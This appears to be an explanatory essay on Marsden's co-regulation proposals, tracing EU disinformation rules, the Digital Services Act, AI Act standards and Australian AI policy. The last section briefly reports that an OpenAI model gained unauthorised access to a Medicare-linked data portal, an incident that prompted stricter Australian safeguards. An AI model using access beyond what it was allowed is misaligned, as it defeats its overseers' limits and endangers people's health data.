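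They also counted more than 40 national laws against disinformation by March 2019, and argued that governments had passed them because the threat seemed serious, despite the lack of evidence. Legislators had acted quickly, but the count does not show that co-regulation would have worked better, because the laws had not been compared with co-regulatory schemes for the same problem.

*Responding to Disinformation* (Marsden, Brown and Veale, 2021) broadened the subject from platforms to the whole electoral cycle. It drew on research for the Commonwealth, the European Parliament and UNESCO that covered more than half the world's countries. Its ten recommendations concern both regulatory action and "forbearance", that is, when governments should hold back.

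*Red Lines & Baselines* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more detailed design. A regulator would set broad principles, and a body of government, industry and civil society representatives would turn them into an industry charter. Platforms would apply the charter, an independent board would report on their performance, and the regulator could then impose penalties. Marsden and Meyer wrote the introduction to the chapter on this model.

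### When the state approves the code

The main danger in Marsden's proposal is that approval gives a government influence over what platforms remove. A draft Council of Europe paper warned that co-regulation can lead to "opaque reciprocities" that undermine the rule of law and free expression. A platform might, for instance, remove posts that ministers dislike in return for gentler treatment elsewhere. No law would ban the posts, so the people who wrote them would have little to challenge in court.

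Marsden and Meyer warned that a co-regulator would "censor citizens directly", so they insisted on independent appeals. They wanted the regulator to be independent of both government and the companies it regulated. Any restriction on expression would need a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and would have to be necessary and use the least restrictive means available. They also wanted proof that disinformation was illegal before anyone filtered or blocked it.

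An appeal would help the man in Ghent, because the platform applied its rule to him by mistake, but not someone whose post breaks a rule that is too broad. To help that person, a court would have to be able to review the code itself.

Requiring proof of illegality is a much stronger safeguard, but it limits what a code could do, because much disinformation is lawful. If platforms could block only illegal content, an approved code would mostly have to rely on labelling, action against bots and openness about political advertising. That fits Marsden and Meyer's preference for labels over suppression, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted false stories removed before an election.

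### The Digital Services Act and the disinformation code

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, would give the man in Ghent much of what Marsden and Meyer had recommended. Under Article 17, the platform has to tell him why it suspended him and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone, so a person has to be involved, but only after the suspension. He can then go to court or, under Article 21, to a certified dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

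The largest platforms also have to assess the risks they pose to elections and fundamental rights, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which addresses Marsden and Meyer's objection to audits without penalties. Kaye and civil society groups had also called for better appeals and reporting, so the law's resemblance to the study is weak evidence of influence.

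The Act does not ban disinformation that is otherwise lawful. In an article on how the Act applies to the biggest platforms, Enarsson finds that the EU avoids censoring content by requiring platforms to manage risks instead. But she also finds that the Commission relies on soft law to steer platforms, meaning guidance and codes that are not formally binding. This approach keeps the state out of decisions about individual posts, but it also leaves room for the kind of informal pressure that Marsden had hoped co-regulation would bring into the open.

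The disinformation code is the clearest example. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed the first version in 2018 as a form of self-regulation. An advisory group, the Sounding Board, criticised it for having no measurable outcomes, and Marsden and Meyer discussed it under both option 1 and option 2. *Self-regulation 2:0?*, a commentary on the EU's later plans, called the early approach "haphazard" and the promised reforms vague. Signatories agreed a stronger version in 2022. Since July 2025 it has been a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and the largest platforms' annual audits cover their commitments under it.

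A platform can refuse to sign the code, or leave it as Twitter did in 2023, but the Act's recitals allow the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal when deciding whether a platform has broken the law. The code now has public endorsement, audits and some legal pressure behind it, which puts it between options 2 and 4. If signatories systematically fail to comply with the code, the Commission can invite them to act, and it can fine a large platform that neglects its duty under the Act to reduce risks. But it cannot replace the code with its own rules, a power that Marsden's definition of co-regulation requires.

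## Is the EU AI Act co-regulation, and does Marsden expect it to work?

The standards system in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is co-regulation under Marsden's definition because the European Commission can replace industry's rules. Private standards bodies write most of the technical detail, but the Commission decides whether to recognise their work and can write its own version if theirs is late or inadequate. However, in June 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Marsden saw "very little prospect" of it successfully regulating the worst excesses of AI, according to the Monash University press release *Monash Experts*.

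### How the Act divides the work

Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act is built on Europe's product safety law. Under that law, legislators set general requirements for products such as toys and lifts, and standards bodies work out what those requirements mean in practice. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and barely regulates most others. Its detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring people, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits.

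These requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the Act gives no figure. The Commission therefore asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that fill in the detail. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers.

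Companies can ignore the standards and prove in some other way that they comply, but few are likely to, because they would have to persuade the authorities from scratch.

The Commission's power to write its own rules, called common specifications, is the legislative backstop. The Commission can use it if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline or do not deal properly with fundamental rights. Elected politicians have less influence. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards.

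### From risk assessment to CE mark

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to go through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. It checks its training data for bias, documents how the system works, and designs it so that a person can oversee it.
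3. It assesses its own compliance. The Act does not require an outside body to check recruitment software.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling.

The CE mark is the symbol on toys and kettles that lets companies sell a product throughout the European market. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) noted in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had used it before to show that a product respected fundamental rights.

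A standard on bias would have to specify how to measure it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women have the experience the employer wants. Software that picks out exactly those 800 people makes no mistakes, but it recommends women at 60% of the rate for men. It would pass a test based on error rates but fail one that required the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's, a rule of thumb in American employment law. To pass the second test, the software would have to recommend another 100 women who lack the experience, or reject 125 men who have it.

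Engineers can calculate the results of both tests, but choosing between them means deciding what equal treatment requires. Under the Act, a standards committee might make that choice or leave it to the company. The applicants would have no part in the choice, but the employer would have to tell them it was using the software, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation.

The presumption of conformity, however, covers the AI Act's requirements but not discrimination law, so a court could still find that the employer had discriminated against women. Authorities can also act against a system that meets every standard if they find it dangerous in practice.

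### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

In *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation?*, a conference paper on the draft Act, Marsden and Marta Cantero Gamito, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu, criticised this division of work. They developed the paper into a journal article in 2024. They accepted that co-regulation has advantages but listed its risks, including conflicts of interest, a lack of transparency, and standard-setters who are not competent to assess human rights problems.

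The 2024 article questions whether technical experts are equipped to set thresholds for acceptable risk. An engineer may be able to estimate how often the Lyon company's software will wrongly reject a qualified applicant. But engineering can't determine whether one rejection in 20 is tolerable, because that depends on how much a lost job matters compared with the employer's savings.

Cantero Gamito and Marsden also argued that standard-setting lacks people who could speak for those affected. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had similarly argued that consumer organisations have few resources to take part in obscure technical committees, and that most affected communities have no experience of standards. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) wrote that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret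 fundamental rights.

The Commission knew about the problem. According to CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, the Commission's draft request told CEN and CENELEC to include human rights expertise and civil society in the work. Some critics thought that even this was far from enough. A trade union or disability charity would still have to find the money to attend months of meetings.

Cantero Gamito and Marsden wanted continuous public involvement in writing, monitoring and revising the standards, and more open methods for identifying risks. They also called for better training, certification and surveillance, and for local risk assessments that account for each country's language, institutions and culture. Local assessments are hard to reconcile with a harmonised standard, which is meant to let a company meet one set of rules and sell everywhere in the EU. They make sense for recruitment,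 since software that reads French CVs well may misjudge Estonian ones. But somebody would have to decide which differences justify a separate assessment, and small companies would struggle to pay for many of them.

### The case for standards, and an alternative

Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, call European standards key to implementing the Act. There is a good practical case for this. Without standards, the Lyon company would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in different countries might disagree. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with this uncertainty more easily than small ones can. Legislators could not sensibly write an accuracy figure into the Act for every kind of system, and would struggle to keep the figures up to date.

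Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have both been involved in setting the AI standards and accept part of this case. They think the current process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. But they argue that it gives well-resourced companies too much influence when a standard affects fundamental rights.

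They propose splitting the work between the standards bodies and the Commission. The Commission would take charge where a standard could put a provider's interests in direct conflict with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically controversial. It would then issue common specifications after a more open process. The standards bodies would keep the rest. For example, CEN and CENELEC might keep the standard for recording a recruitment system's activity, while the Commission would decide how to measure bias.

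This is a bigger change than better representation on the existing committees. It would also make it clearer to the public whom to hold responsible, which is one of Marsden's main reasons for preferring co-regulation. But the Commission would still need technical advice, often from the same companies, so the risk of capture would remain. The line between the tracks is also unclear. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria, and even a record-keeping standard affects rights if it determines what evidence a rejected applicant can obtain.

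### Late standards and a later deadline

The standards bodies have been slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the history. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

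Yeung had suggested that the Commission respond to the missed August deadline by issuing common specifications. Instead, EU legislators postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date for recruitment software and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay.

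This is a serious problem for the Act as co-regulation. The backstop should pressure private rule-makers to deliver, but here their lateness gave companies more time before the law applied. The standards covered a new subject and the original timetable was short, so their lateness is not evidence that anyone delayed on purpose.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticised the postponement, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Marsden had worried that the Act would demand too little. She thinks the EU should have simplified the requirements instead of just postponing them.

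### Could the Act deregulate AI?

Marsden said in the June 2023 press release that the Act "could actually deregulate the AI industry, compared to national laws in Europe". He made the same argument in a talk in Sydney, according to the Allens Hub's *European AI Regulations with Chris Marsden*.

The argument depends on pre-emption, the rule that national law must give way where EU law already covers a subject. The Act is meant to let AI systems move freely between member states, and it stops governments from adding restrictions that it doesn't explicitly allow. It defines AI broadly but places detailed requirements on relatively few systems. If France wanted to require audits of a system that the Act treats as low-risk, the system's maker could argue that EU law already covered it. If that argument succeeded, the maker would face neither French audits nor the EU's high-risk requirements.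 Marsden warned that the law could end up protecting AI companies from regulation of their harmful products.

The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on what member states would otherwise have done. Marsden named no national law that the Act would displace. Data protection law still applies alongside the Act, and member states may adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI. It is less clear whether this exception covers people who have only applied for a job.

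Marsden expected more from the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, and said that the Irish regulator had just stopped Google from deploying "AI-assisted search". This was an exaggeration, because the product was Google's chatbot Bard and the regulator's privacy concerns delayed its European launch by about a month. Still, the episode shows that data protection law could affect an AI product years before the AI Act applied.

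His wider point has held up well for recruitment. Until December 2027, rejected applicants will have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, but an employer may be able to avoid this by having a manager review the software's ranking.

### Trams, scooters and AI companies

In *AI Co-regulation*, a talk at the University of Iceland, Marsden compared AI regulation with traffic in Melbourne, where trams share the streets with scooters. He described trams as rigorously regulated, like trains and airlines, and traced this approach to Britain's railway laws of the 1840s. He said scooters are only as safe as their unlicensed drivers. In his slides, he links the "anarchy of the scooter" to the AI Act's "presumptive deregulation" and calls for transparency and co-regulatory codes of conduct "with teeth".

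The comparison distinguishes rules from the checks that make them work. Scooter riders have to obey traffic rules too, but a tram company has to satisfy a regulator before it carries passengers, and investigators look into serious crashes. The Lyon company's recruitment software falls somewhere in between, since it must meet detailed requirements but its maker checks whether it does.

Marsden has also criticized leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. According to SCL's *Shaping the Shape-Shifters*, he called self-regulation "unregulation" at a policy forum in 2025. The same year, in Monash University's *AI friend or foe*, he expressed interest in a "digital duty of care", a legal duty on technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm to their users.

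The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the week of the forum. The code covers the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and these models fall under a separate chapter of the Act. Its safety rules apply to the most capable models and include evaluating them and reporting serious incidents. The code resembles the harmonised standards in some ways but has a different legal effect.

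| | Harmonised standards | General-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | CEN and CENELEC | Independent experts chosen by the Commission, after consulting companies and others |
| Who approves them? | The Commission | The Commission and a board of member states' representatives |
| Must companies follow them? | No | No |
| What does a company gain? | A presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption |
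| Were they ready by October 2026? | Only one high-risk standard | Yes, since July 2025 |

A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act's rules. The code therefore has more force than the voluntary promises that Marsden calls unregulation.

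It also counts against one of his predictions. In 2023 he thought regulation might become more centralised if the EU's proposed AI Office became a separate agency, which he said could be a decade away. The AI Office is still part of the Commission, yet the Commission already supervises general-purpose models directly. It is uncertain how strict it will be. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis of the code's second draft, found that ambiguities in the text gave the AI Office wide discretion. A cautious Commission could therefore enforce the code weakly.

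### Australia and the "very low bar"

In 2023 Marsden said that the AI Act would set "a very low bar for the Australian government to match or exceed", but Australia did neither over the next few years. The government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in 2024, but dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. It relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance instead. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* notes that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended against mandatory guardrails a few months earlier because they might discourage innovation.

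The government changed course in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation would follow in early 2027. The plan focused on data centres' energy use and payment for creative work. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, called it a good starting point but considered it softer than mandatory guardrails.

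A security breach then led to a stricter plan. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents to the government quickly. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would have to carry out risk assessments and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

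The plan is closer to statutory regulation than to the enforceable code Marsden wanted, because legislation would impose these duties directly. If it becomes law, Australia could match or exceed the EU's rules for the most advanced models. But the plan targets the companies that build those models, so it would do little for a job applicant wrongly rejected by ordinary recruitment software.
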